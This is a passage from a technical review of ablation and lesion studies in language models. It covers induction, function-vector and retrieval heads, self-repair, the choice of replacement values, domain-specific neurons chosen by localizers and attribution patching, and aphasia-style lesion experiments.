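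The copy without function-vector heads predicts worse than the other damaged copy at both positions, but the gap between its performance at the two positions is the same as the intact model's.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison on three models with about 3 billion weights or fewer and also reported the loss at each position. All three models reproduced the reversal on the two original measures. But in the standard model, ablating the 9% of heads with the highest function-vector scores raised the loss more than ablating the same share of induction heads, both early and late in the text, except at the first few tokens. The copy without function-vector heads was worse both at the tasks with examples and at prediction, so there was no crossover.

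The crossover did persist in the other two models, which reuse layers. One grew during training by copying its own layers, and the other runs a block of eight layers twice on every prompt. In both, the function-vector lesion did more harm to the tasks with examples, and the induction lesion did more harm to predictions late in a long text. Different amounts of one shared ability can't explain this.

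Both abilities are forms of in-context learning, so benchmarks that treat it as one ability may combine two. They are related, though. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the training of the Pythia models and found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, while no function-vector heads became induction heads.

### Copying words and copying meanings

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found a clearer reversal between two ways of copying. Token induction heads copy exact tokens, while concept induction heads copy a word's meaning, which the model can then express differently, for example in another language.

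Ablating concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but the models could still reproduce text. Ablating token heads made them fail at copying nonsense, but they could still do the other tasks. When a model without its token heads was asked to copy a sentence word for word, it paraphrased. It also rewrote a piece of code in a different but equivalent form.

Neither difficulty nor a single shared resource can produce this pattern. The separation between translation and verbatim copying was weaker for single-token words. Both abilities are also narrow, whereas factor analyses of benchmarks try to explain broad ones such as knowledge and reasoning.

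Nonsense text is the more informative test here because a model can copy meaningful text by either route. Testing only ordinary sentences might have made the token heads seem less important than they are.

### Finding a fact in a long prompt

Retrieval heads copy a specific piece of information from a long prompt into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them with a test that hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. A head gets credit for a needle token if it attends most strongly to that token as the model writes it. The head's score is the fraction of needle tokens it gets credit for, so 9 out of 10 gives 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and counted heads above 0.1 as retrieval heads.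 These made up about 3 to 6% of all heads.

With the 50 strongest retrieval heads switched off, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Switching off random heads did much less harm. With only some of the retrieval heads off, a model might mention the sandwich from the needle but leave out the park. With more of them off, it made up an answer.

Wu and colleagues also tested other tasks, using a Mistral model with 7 billion weights. Its score for extracting answers from recent news articles fell by up to 23%. On MMLU, GSM8K and MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the lesion had little effect when the model answered directly but did considerable harm when it wrote out its reasoning first. They found that the damaged model overlooked important details in the question.

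The GSM8K result may be a floor effect, since a model of this size can probably solve few of these problems without writing out the steps. The MMLU result is better evidence that stored knowledge survived. Jin's team found the opposite order under weight pruning, where recall failed before the ability to use information in the prompt. Together, the two results resemble a double dissociation between recalling facts and finding them in the prompt. However, they come from different models, and MMLU is multiple-choice, while Jin's recall test required written answers. Pruning the weights and ablating the retrieval heads of one model, then testing it on closed-book and open-book TriviaQA, would show whether pruning lowers closed-book scores more and ablation lowers open-book scores more.

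Two studies from 2026 found the same retrieval deficit in newer models. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* used prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, and *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* tested a model that reads both text and images.

| Study | Model | Heads ablated | Retrieval without them | Retrieval without as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* | OLMo-2 | 87 | 100% → 0% | 100% |
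| *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* | Qwen2.5 | 58 | 100% → 58% | 100% |
| *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* | Qwen3-VL-8B | 58 | Severe failure | Less harm than the retrieval heads |

The first of these studies calls its result a double dissociation, but it compares two lesions on only one task. The perfect scores after the random lesion may also be a ceiling effect.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) used a stricter rule, keeping a head only if ablating it hurt retrieval more than it hurt performance in three closely matched control conditions. Because this rule selects heads that show a single dissociation, the dissociation counts as evidence only if it also appears on new prompts.

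Song and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time from LLaMA-1 7B and tested whether the model could still return the value stored under a given key. They chose heads in layers 8 and 10 because accuracy had dipped when they removed either whole layer. Removing a single head in layer 8 lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points, and the losses in layer 10 were smaller. They did not report how removing these heads affected any other task. They chose the layers and measured the heads on the same task, so the largest losses are probably overestimates.

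The same study removed single heads from the last layer of Qwen3-8B. Removing some of them cut GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the others made little difference. The drop is far larger than the earlier effect, but it was again measured on only one task. A head in the last layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next word, so removing one might have disrupted the model's writing as much as its arithmetic.

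### When other heads take over

A model may still perform a task after losing a head it normally uses for that task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and identified 26 heads in seven groups. Three of the heads, which they called name movers, copy "Mary" into the answer. When the researchers switched off the name movers, other heads that normally contribute little, which they called backup heads, began to copy the name instead.

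*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) uses a toy model to show why an ablation alone cannot reveal this. In the model, a head writes a number, a later part responds to it, and the output is the sum of the number and the response.

| | Head | Later part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Self-repair, head ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |

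Ablating the head does not change the output in either case. In the first, the head never affected the output because the later part always cancelled its effect. In the second, the head performed the whole task until it was ablated, and then another part of the model took over.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. Later components made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied widely between prompts, and sometimes they overcorrected. Rushing and Nanda traced some of the repair to a few neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so once the head is ablated.

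Another source is the rescaling that a model applies to its final vector. Suppose a head contributes 4 to the evidence for the right answer, the rest of the model contributes 6, and the rescaling divides by the vector's size, which is 20. The result is 10/20 = 0.50. Without the head, it would be 6/20 = 0.30 if the vector's size stayed the same. But removing the head also shrinks the vector, say to 16, so the result is 6/16 = 0.375. The rescaling has undone more than a third of the drop, although no part of the model has learned anything or taken over the head's function.

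Self-repair can make a shared head look specialized. If arithmetic and translation both use a head, but only translation has a backup, ablating the head impairs only arithmetic, producing a single dissociation. The remedy is to ablate the backups too, but a researcher first has to find them, and ablating each additional head makes general damage more likely.

Redundancy also seems to be common. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) found that models trained with many heads could often lose a large share of them with little effect on performance. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) cites a later study by Bansal and colleagues that removed up to 70% of the heads from a version of OPT with 66 billion weights, with minimal decline on a range of tasks.

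These heads may have been unused, or several may have been able to do the same job. If any one of ten heads can supply a name, ablating them one at a time will make each look unimportant. Redundancy also makes random heads a weak control. Most random lesions are harmless, so a set of heads whose removal does more harm is important, but it may not serve only one ability. Heads chosen for a different job, as in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison, are a better control.

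Bansal and colleagues also found that largely the same heads mattered for in-context learning across tasks, as expected if the tasks rely on a shared ability. Lesions that impair only one task may therefore be easiest to find for narrow skills that few other tasks need, such as copying nonsense.

### What replaces the missing head

Zero ablation is usually harsher than mean ablation because it also gives later layers an unfamiliar input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that it had to keep more parts of a model to preserve performance on a task when it zeroed the other parts than when it replaced them with their average outputs.

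Replacing a head's output with its average also has problems, because the average depends on the prompts. For example, a function-vector head's average output over antonym prompts still carries the information that the task is to give antonyms. Replacing the output with that average would remove little that the task needs, so the head would look unimportant. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over many tasks, which removes the information that identifies the task. They also tried replacing the output with zeros and with the outputs of other heads, and their main finding held.

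Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replace a head's output with the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so any remaining loss should come from the missing information rather than from an unfamiliar input. Zero and the average are also constants, so the best constant should do no more harm than either on the data used to choose it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's computations, searches for this constant by starting from the average and adjusting it step by step.

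The choice can create or remove a dissociation. Suppose one head's ablation raises the loss on two tasks by these amounts:

| Replacement | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Best constant | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the head's output is replaced with zeros, the head seems to matter mainly for task A, but when it is replaced with the best constant, the head matters equally for both tasks. Most of the harm that zeroing did to task A came from the unfamiliar input. If a researcher searches for the best constant separately for each task, the two tasks receive different lesions. A fair comparison would use the same constant for both, chosen on a mixture of their prompts.

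## Ablating neurons chosen for one cognitive domain

Ablating attention heads has mostly separated narrow skills, such as copying nonsense and translating words. To test whether broad abilities such as language and reasoning are separate, researchers need lesions aimed at a whole domain. They mainly choose the units to ablate with a localizer, which picks those whose activity differs most between two kinds of input, or with attribution patching, which also estimates how much each neuron affects the model's answer.

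### Localizers

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity in two conditions that are alike except in language, as Kean's team did with sentences and lists of nonsense words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave 18 language models the same kind of material, 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. The study's units are the numbers in the vector that each layer outputs. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so it has 131,072 units.

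For each unit, they compared how strongly it responded to the two kinds of input:

*t* = (mean on sentences − mean on non-words) / √(variance on sentences / 240 + variance on non-words / 240).

A high *t* means that the unit responds more strongly to sentences, and that the difference is large relative to the unit's usual variation. In ten of the models, the researchers switched off the 1% of units with the highest *t*. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen units, using three random draws per model.

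BLiMP tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 50%. The ten intact models averaged 82.7%. Removing their language units lowered the average to 58.7%, while removing random units lowered it only to 80.8%. Gemma-2B fell from 81% to 56% after losing just 46 language units.

This lesion ruins the model, so it does not separate language from other abilities. After "The quick brown fox", the damaged Mistral model wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that such a model cannot do any task posed in words. The patients with aphasia in Kean's study could still work on rows of numbers and visual patterns, but a language model can receive a problem only in words.

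The lesion may not be specific to language units. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) also looked for a division between language and other abilities, in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* They point out that a few units in these models have values up to 20 times larger than the others in their layer, and that disturbing them is disastrous for the model. They suspect that the localizer picks up these outliers.

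The formula partly prevents this, because a unit that is 20 times larger and also varies 20 times more gets the same *t*. But suppose one unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another averages 100 and 98, with a standard deviation of 2. Both have a *t* of about 11. Setting the first to zero changes the vector by about 1, while setting the second to zero changes it by about 100, even though the second unit's averages for sentences and non-words differ by only 2.

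Random units are a weak control for this problem. They match the lesion's size but not the importance of its units, and a random draw will usually miss the few critical ones. In Gemma-2B, random lesions lowered the BLiMP score by 9 points, far more than in any other model, perhaps because one of the three draws included a critical unit.

### Reasoning and social units

AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried two more localizers from neuroscience on ten models. To find reasoning units, they compared hard sums such as 151 + 192 with easy ones such as 7 + 15. To find social units, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or text. By their count, ablating the top 1% of units had the expected effect in three of the ten models for reasoning and in four for social understanding.

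The table shows scores on multiple-choice problems from MATH, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers saw specialized reasoning units only in the first three models.

| Model | Intact | Without reasoning units | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 40.3% | 32.1% | 41.6% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 36.7% | 32.9% | 35.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.4% | 25.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 39.8% | 39.4% |

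Llama-2-13B had little ability even before the lesion. In Qwen2.5-3B, the random lesion did as much harm as the targeted one. AlKhamissi and colleagues also expected specialized units to matter more for harder problems, but in Phi-3.5-Mini the loss from lesioning them shrank from 14 points at the easiest of the five levels to under 5 at the hardest, although that may be a floor effect.

The social test asks where a character will look for an object or thinks it is. If the character was away when someone moved the object, the right answer is its old location. In the four models with the clearest effect, ablating social units lowered scores on these false-belief questions by 14 to 16 points, compared with 4 to 10 for random units. Scores hardly changed when the character had seen the move. The models may have become worse at tracking beliefs, but becoming more likely to name the object's current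 location would produce much the same scores. Phi-3.5-Mini shows an extreme version of this tendency to name the current location. Both the targeted and the random lesion cut its score on false-belief questions from 51% to 18%, while its score on the other questions rose from 86% to 97% or more.

The largest of these models has 13 billion weights, and the researchers suggest that specialization might emerge in larger ones.

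### Attribution patching

A unit can respond differently to two inputs without affecting what the model does. Attribution patching therefore combines two measurements. It needs pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different right answers, such as "The keys on the table" (are) and "The key on the table" (is). The quantity of interest is the gap between the model's score for "are" and its score for "is". The attribution of neuron *i* is

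attribution(*i*) = (*z*(*i*, original) − *z*(*i*, alternative)) × gradient(*i*),

where *z* is the neuron's activation on each prompt and the gradient says how much the gap changes when the activation rises by a small amount, per unit of activation.

Suppose the gap on the "keys" prompt is 2.0. A neuron's activation is 3.0 on "keys" and 0.5 on "key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its attribution is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so replacing 3.0 with 0.5 should shrink the gap to about 1.5. The table compares this neuron, A, with two others.

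| Neuron | Activation on "keys" | Activation on "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Neuron B detects the plural but hardly affects the verb. Neuron C strongly affects the verb but does the same thing on both prompts.

Attribution patching is an approximation, because the gap may not change linearly as the activation moves from 3.0 to 0.5. It is faster than measuring the exact effect, which takes a separate run for each of the millions of neurons in a large model. Attribution patching scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

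### Forty-six tasks in four domains

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied this method to six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion weights each. They used 46 tasks in four domains, each corresponding to a separate network in the human brain.

| Domain | Tasks | Example prompts | Answers |
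|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "Some customers know these" / "Some customers know this" | men / man |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | "132 - 129 =" / "130 - 129 =" | 3 / 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Is a bottle or a brick easier to stack? / harder to stack? | brick / bottle |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel? / Ali just lost it | joyful / sad |

Formal reasoning includes arithmetic, logic and computer code. Many of these exact tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so Han and colleagues describe the assignment of the tasks to brain networks as a well-motivated hypothesis.

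For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons with the highest attribution, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each set has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 457 neurons when they are in the same domain and about 117 when they are not. Two random sets of 2,000 from two million neurons would share about 2. The domains are therefore far from fully separate, since tasks from different domains share more than 50 times as many neurons as expected by chance.

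A clustering program given only the overlaps sorted the tasks into four groups that largely matched the four domains. The agreement was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The neurons for the three reasoning domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers. Language had neurons there too, but also many in the early layers. Removing a whole layer would therefore damage several domains at once, even if they shared no neurons.

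To test whether the neurons chosen for one task affect performance on another, the researchers ablated each task's set while the model did each of the other tasks, which gave 2,070 ordered pairs. They ablated a neuron by replacing its activation with its value on the other version of the problem. For example, while the model worked on 132 − 129, the chosen neurons had the values they would have on 130 − 129. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

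| Domain | Own neurons, own tasks | Own neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The overall figure of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average loss of about 19 points. The difference between same-domain and cross-domain losses was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning.

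### The closest thing to a double dissociation

Most of the evidence from pruning, quantization and layer removal consists of single dissociations, or of opposite results from different models and tests. Han and colleagues damaged the same models in several ways and tested every copy on the same tasks. Ablating language neurons lowers scores on language tasks by about 20 points, and ablating formal-reasoning neurons lowers scores on formal tasks by about 32. Based on the averages in the table, each lesion lowers scores in the other domain by less than 1 point, assuming that no lesion improved any score. Different amounts of one shared ability cannot produce this crossover.

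Differences in difficulty are also unlikely to explain the pattern, because the intact models scored similarly in all four domains, from 81% to 85%. Each set of neurons was also tested on tasks other than the one used to choose it, which reduces the risk that the effect came from a set chosen by chance. The same pattern appeared in all six models, with same-domain losses of 18 to 26 points and cross-domain losses of 2 to 4.

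The case for separating physical from social reasoning is weaker. A crossover requires that ablating physical neurons lower social task scores by less than ablating social neurons does, which is only 7.9 points. Social tasks lose 3.7 points on average when other domains' neurons are ablated, but the loss from ablating physical neurons could still exceed 7.9 points if they account for most of that harm.

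The paper also gives one example, a question about a rubber band left in a hot car. Without its language neurons, Qwen2.5-32B gave correct physics in faulty grammar, and without its physical-reasoning neurons it gave wrong physics in good grammar. This required a lesion 50 times larger than in the main experiment, with the neurons set to zero.

### Similar tasks and shared vocabulary

Testing on a different task is a weak check when the tasks resemble each other. Three of the eight language tasks concern agreement between words like "this" and the noun that follows. Adding two numbers written in digits and adding two numbers written in words count as separate formal tasks. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case. Ablating neurons chosen for one of these tasks might affect another because the two share a template or require the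 same kind of answer.

Han and colleagues tested whether similar wording could explain the overlaps by grouping the tasks by prompt similarity, using four measures of vocabulary and meaning. The best of these groupings matched the domains with a score of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the grouping based on neurons. In a further analysis, being in the same domain predicted more overlap than similarity of meaning did alone. But the effect of domain was about a third as large with the best measure of sentence meaning as with the cruder measures, so similar content probably explains part of the result.

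They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights that does well on the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks. Language tasks still shared neurons, but the three reasoning domains hardly separated. This suggests that vocabulary alone isn't enough to separate the domains, because GPT-2 can represent the meanings of the words. However, GPT-2 mostly preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Neurons selected for a contrast that barely affects the model's answers may be largely noise, so we should expect little overlap among them, whatever causes the overlap in larger models.

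Neither control accounts for the type of answer a task requires. Most formal tasks call for a number, while most tasks in the other domains call for a word or phrase, so neurons that only help produce numbers would count as formal-reasoning neurons. Comparing arithmetic with language tasks that require a number, such as counting the words in a sentence, would help show whether the neurons support formal reasoning or only number production.

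### Is grammar one ability?

If language is a single domain inside a model, different grammatical tasks should use mostly the same parts. Hanna and colleagues tested this in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five of their tasks covered the form of language and included matching verbs to subjects, making plurals of invented words and naming the category of a word ("Roses are a type of"). The other five covered the use of language and included keeping track of which object is in which box, comparing years and naming capitals.

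For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between a model's parts that is enough to do the task when prompts of the opposite kind supply the values everywhere else. They measured how well a circuit works by its faithfulness:

*F* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(corrupted)) / (*m*(intact) − *m*(corrupted)),

where *m* is the model's performance, such as the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers. If the gap is 4 in the intact model, −3 when every value comes from the opposite prompt, and 3 when only the circuit keeps its own values, *F* is 6/7, or 86%. The researchers added connections until each circuit reached 85%. This took between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections on average.

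They compared the circuits by overlap, the share of connections that two circuits have in common, and by transfer, the faithfulness of one task's circuit when used for another task.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Both about the form of language | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both about using language | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

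The overlap figures give little support to a single language system, because two grammatical tasks share hardly more connections than a grammatical task and a reasoning task. The transfer figures favor a division, and when the researchers clustered the tasks by transfer, all five form tasks fell into one group. But a transfer of 0.11 means one grammatical circuit can do very little of another's task. The grouping became clearer when the researchers built circuits from single units instead of connections.

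Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, offer a way to reconcile this with the strong language cluster. In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights, they located units for each of BLiMP's 67 grammatical phenomena by comparing grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. They chose the units using half of the sentence pairs and tested the effect of removing them on the other half. Removing the top 1% lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma.

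The units chosen on the two halves overlapped by 63 to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. When the researchers randomly divided grammatical sentences into two groups and ran the localizer on those, the overlap was only 1%, as expected by chance. This is evidence against the idea that localizers return the same outlier units every time, although it does not make zeroing an outlier any safer.

Different phenomena mostly relied on different units. The main exception was agreement, in which one word must match another in number or gender. Three kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23% of their units with each other, but only 6 to 8% with other phenomena. Phenomena that linguists group under quantifiers shared almost no units. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. Some of the sharing may reflect a general sensitivity to odd sentences, because agreement units also overlapped by 13% with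 units that responded to swapped nouns or verbs. The study measured the effect of ablating units only on the phenomenon used to find them, so the sharing has not been tested with lesions.

Five of the eight language tasks in the four-domain study are agreement tasks, and a sixth, forming plurals of invented words, also depends on grammatical number. The language cluster that Han and colleagues found may therefore be largely an agreement cluster. If so, their lesions would still separate agreement from arithmetic, but the evidence that all of language forms one domain would be much weaker.

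### Missing information or wrong information

Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on the opposite problem removes the original signal, as most lesions do, but also inserts evidence for the wrong answer. Han and colleagues compared this method with zero and mean ablation in Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the loss on the domain's own tasks, with the loss on other domains' tasks in brackets.

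| Neurons ablated | Value from opposite problem | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

The own-domain loss is larger with every replacement, but the size of the separation depends on which replacement is used. When the neurons carry no information, the model keeps most of its ability in every domain, and the loss in physical reasoning is under 2 points. Other neurons may supply the same information, or later layers may compensate. The large losses in the main experiment show that misleading values in these neurons can reduce performance in their own domain, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model needs the neurons.

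### Dose and ceilings

All the lesions contain the same number of neurons, but they differ in severity. Ablating formal-reasoning neurons costs formal tasks four times as much as ablating social neurons costs social tasks. A fairer comparison would enlarge the social lesion until social tasks also lost about 30 points and then measure the damage elsewhere. The results for different lesion sizes in Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over the four domains, suggest that selectivity would suffer:

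| Neurons ablated | Loss in own domain | Loss in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The researchers think small lesions look selective because the most specialized neurons are at the top of the ranking. Another possible explanation is a ceiling effect in the other domains, since the researchers kept only problems that the intact model solved in both versions, and it probably solved many of these by a wide margin. Measuring the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers would reveal damage that doesn't lower accuracy.

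Keeping only the problems the model solved also includes some it solved by luck. Any disturbance to the model tends to make it fail those problems, but this should affect the results of all the lesions similarly, so it cannot create the difference between a lesion's effect on its own domain and its effect on others.

The experiment included no random lesions, but ablating neurons chosen for another domain is arguably a better control, as it is for attention heads. This control weakens the case that social reasoning is separate, because ablating other domains' neurons lowered performance on social tasks almost half as much as ablating the social neurons did. The nine social tasks range from recognizing emotions to judging manners, and they may not depend on a single mechanism.

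### What a contrast cannot find

Neuron C in the worked example has the strongest effect on the verb, but its attribution is zero because it is equally active on both prompts. Attribution patching gives a score of zero to any such neuron, however essential it is. Localizers also miss anything that responds equally to both conditions, which is useful when a researcher wants to exclude vision from the search for language areas. It is a problem here because the neurons behind a general ability, such as keeping track of the question, would probably be equally active on both versions of a problem.

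The lesions therefore test whether the parts that distinguish one answer from another are separate. They provide little evidence about how much machinery the domains share, and because every lesion was chosen for a particular task, none targeted the common parts. Hanna and colleagues found some of this shared machinery, since every circuit in their study included the feed-forward stage of every layer. The four-domain experiment also tested only feed-forward neurons, not attention heads.

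The four domains also omit fact recall, the ability that pruning studies most often contrast with reasoning, although some of their tasks depend on facts. A model has to know that pottery does not dissolve to solve a physical-reasoning problem, and that sapphires are gems to solve a language problem. A lesion to physical reasoning might therefore be partly a lesion to knowledge about objects. Hanna and colleagues included two recall tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital. When they clustered tasks by transfer, these two formed their own group, separate from grammar and the other tasks. But the two tasks are nearly the same, and both are about geography.

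## Expert and component lesions scored with aphasia tests

The four-domain study counted all wrong answers equally. Clinicians who test people with aphasia also record the type of error, because it helps them tell one kind of aphasia from another. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort, in short phrases with little grammar, but understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense, and often have trouble understanding others. In anomic aphasia the main problem is finding words, and in conduction aphasia it is repeating what someone has just said.

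A standard test is the Western Aphasia Battery. It gives up to 20 points for spontaneous speech and, after scaling, up to 10 each for comprehension, repetition and naming. Doubling the total gives the Aphasia Quotient (AQ), which runs from 0 to 100, and a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The AQ measures severity. The type of aphasia depends on the separate scores, as these two invented patients show:

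| Patient | Speech | Comprehension | Repetition | Naming | AQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's | 9 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 58 |
| Wernicke's | 14 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 58 |

The two profiles have the same Aphasia Quotient (AQ), but one scores higher on speech and the other on comprehension. A clinical battery can therefore reveal dissociations within language, which most benchmarks treat as one ability, but only if researchers report the separate scores.

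### Twenty-one symptoms in five small models

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, made the broadest comparison between damaged models and patients. They used five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about 1 billion weights. Each lesion zeroed a random 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer. An attention stage has four matrices (for queries, keys, values and the output), and a feed-forward stage in these models has three. The 2,528 lesions produced 112,426 scored outputs.

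The prompts came from the Text Aphasia Battery, a written test that asks a model to describe scenes, understand words and sentences, and repeat phrases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each answer for 21 symptoms. One damaged model called the object used for cutting a "kneec". Another, describing a scene, repeatedly wrote "The boy is pushing the girl".

Feed-forward lesions caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers and attention lesions in 56.8%. Roll and colleagues compared the kinds of symptom by the Euclidean distance between the two sets of symptom rates, which was 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the lesion removed the whole matrix. The clearest difference was that feed-forward lesions made the meaning unclear 2.7 points more often.

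The eight symptoms that feed-forward lesions raised most account for nearly all of the 3.7 points, so no symptom can have been more than about 0.7 points more common after attention lesions, and the results don't show a crossover. The mix of symptoms still seems to differ, because a gap of 4.6 points remained when the researchers paired lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms. When they instead paired lesions that disturbed next-word predictions equally, the typical gap was 28 points. But each of those symptom profiles comes from only 20 answers, so two lesions with identical effects could differ by a similar amount by chance. Comparing attention lesions with each other would show how much of the 28 points is noise.

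Symptoms also depended on the depth of the damage. Grammatical symptoms were most common after damage to the first layers, while several problems with meaning were most common after damage to the first half of the model. Fluency symptoms and sound-based errors, such as "kneec", peaked with damage about 60% of the way through the model. Lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect. The peak for sound-based errors is uncertain because the average symptom of this kind appeared in only 0.2% of outputs. In a model with 7 billion weights, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

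The human comparison used 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech: 1,000 from people with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia. The table shows the average frequency of the symptoms in each group.

| Symptoms | Human texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 18.5% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 13.9% | 1.4% |
| Sounds | 4.4% | 0.2% |
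| Repetition loops, stock phrases, going off topic | 15.1% | 32.3% |

Part of the gap comes from the method. The models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. When the researchers added some randomness and a penalty for repetition, the loops disappeared for one of the worst-affected lesions. Transcribed speech also probably contains more false starts than generated text, whether or not the speaker has aphasia. Neither point easily explains why trouble finding words, the most common complaint in aphasia, appeared in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the models' outputs.

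The models differed most from patients in syndromes, which are groups of symptoms that occur together. In a smaller set of texts marked by human experts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted the rule for a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did.

### Experts linked to Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia

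In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started from aphasia syndromes and looked for the corresponding parts of a model. They compared OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers of 64 experts, with OLMo, a similar model without experts. In OLMo, they lesioned groups of feed-forward neurons instead of experts.

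To link parts to syndromes, they trained one copy of each model on 313 samples of speech from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's aphasia. At each training step they multiplied every weight by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that weight. They summed the absolute values of these products for each expert or neuron group, and a high total marked a part as important for imitating that kind of speech. They then lesioned the top 0.5 to 2% of parts (at most about 20 experts in OLMoE) and gave the models the test battery items that work as text.

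The intact models had an AQ between 93.97 and 94.82, barely above the cutoff of 93.8, so even slight damage would count as aphasia. The size of the drop is therefore the useful measure. Targeted lesions lowered the AQ more than random lesions of the same size, especially at the largest doses. But random parts are a weak control here too, because parts with large weights tend to score high on any text. Lesioning the parts that scored highest on transcripts of healthy speakers would have been a better control.

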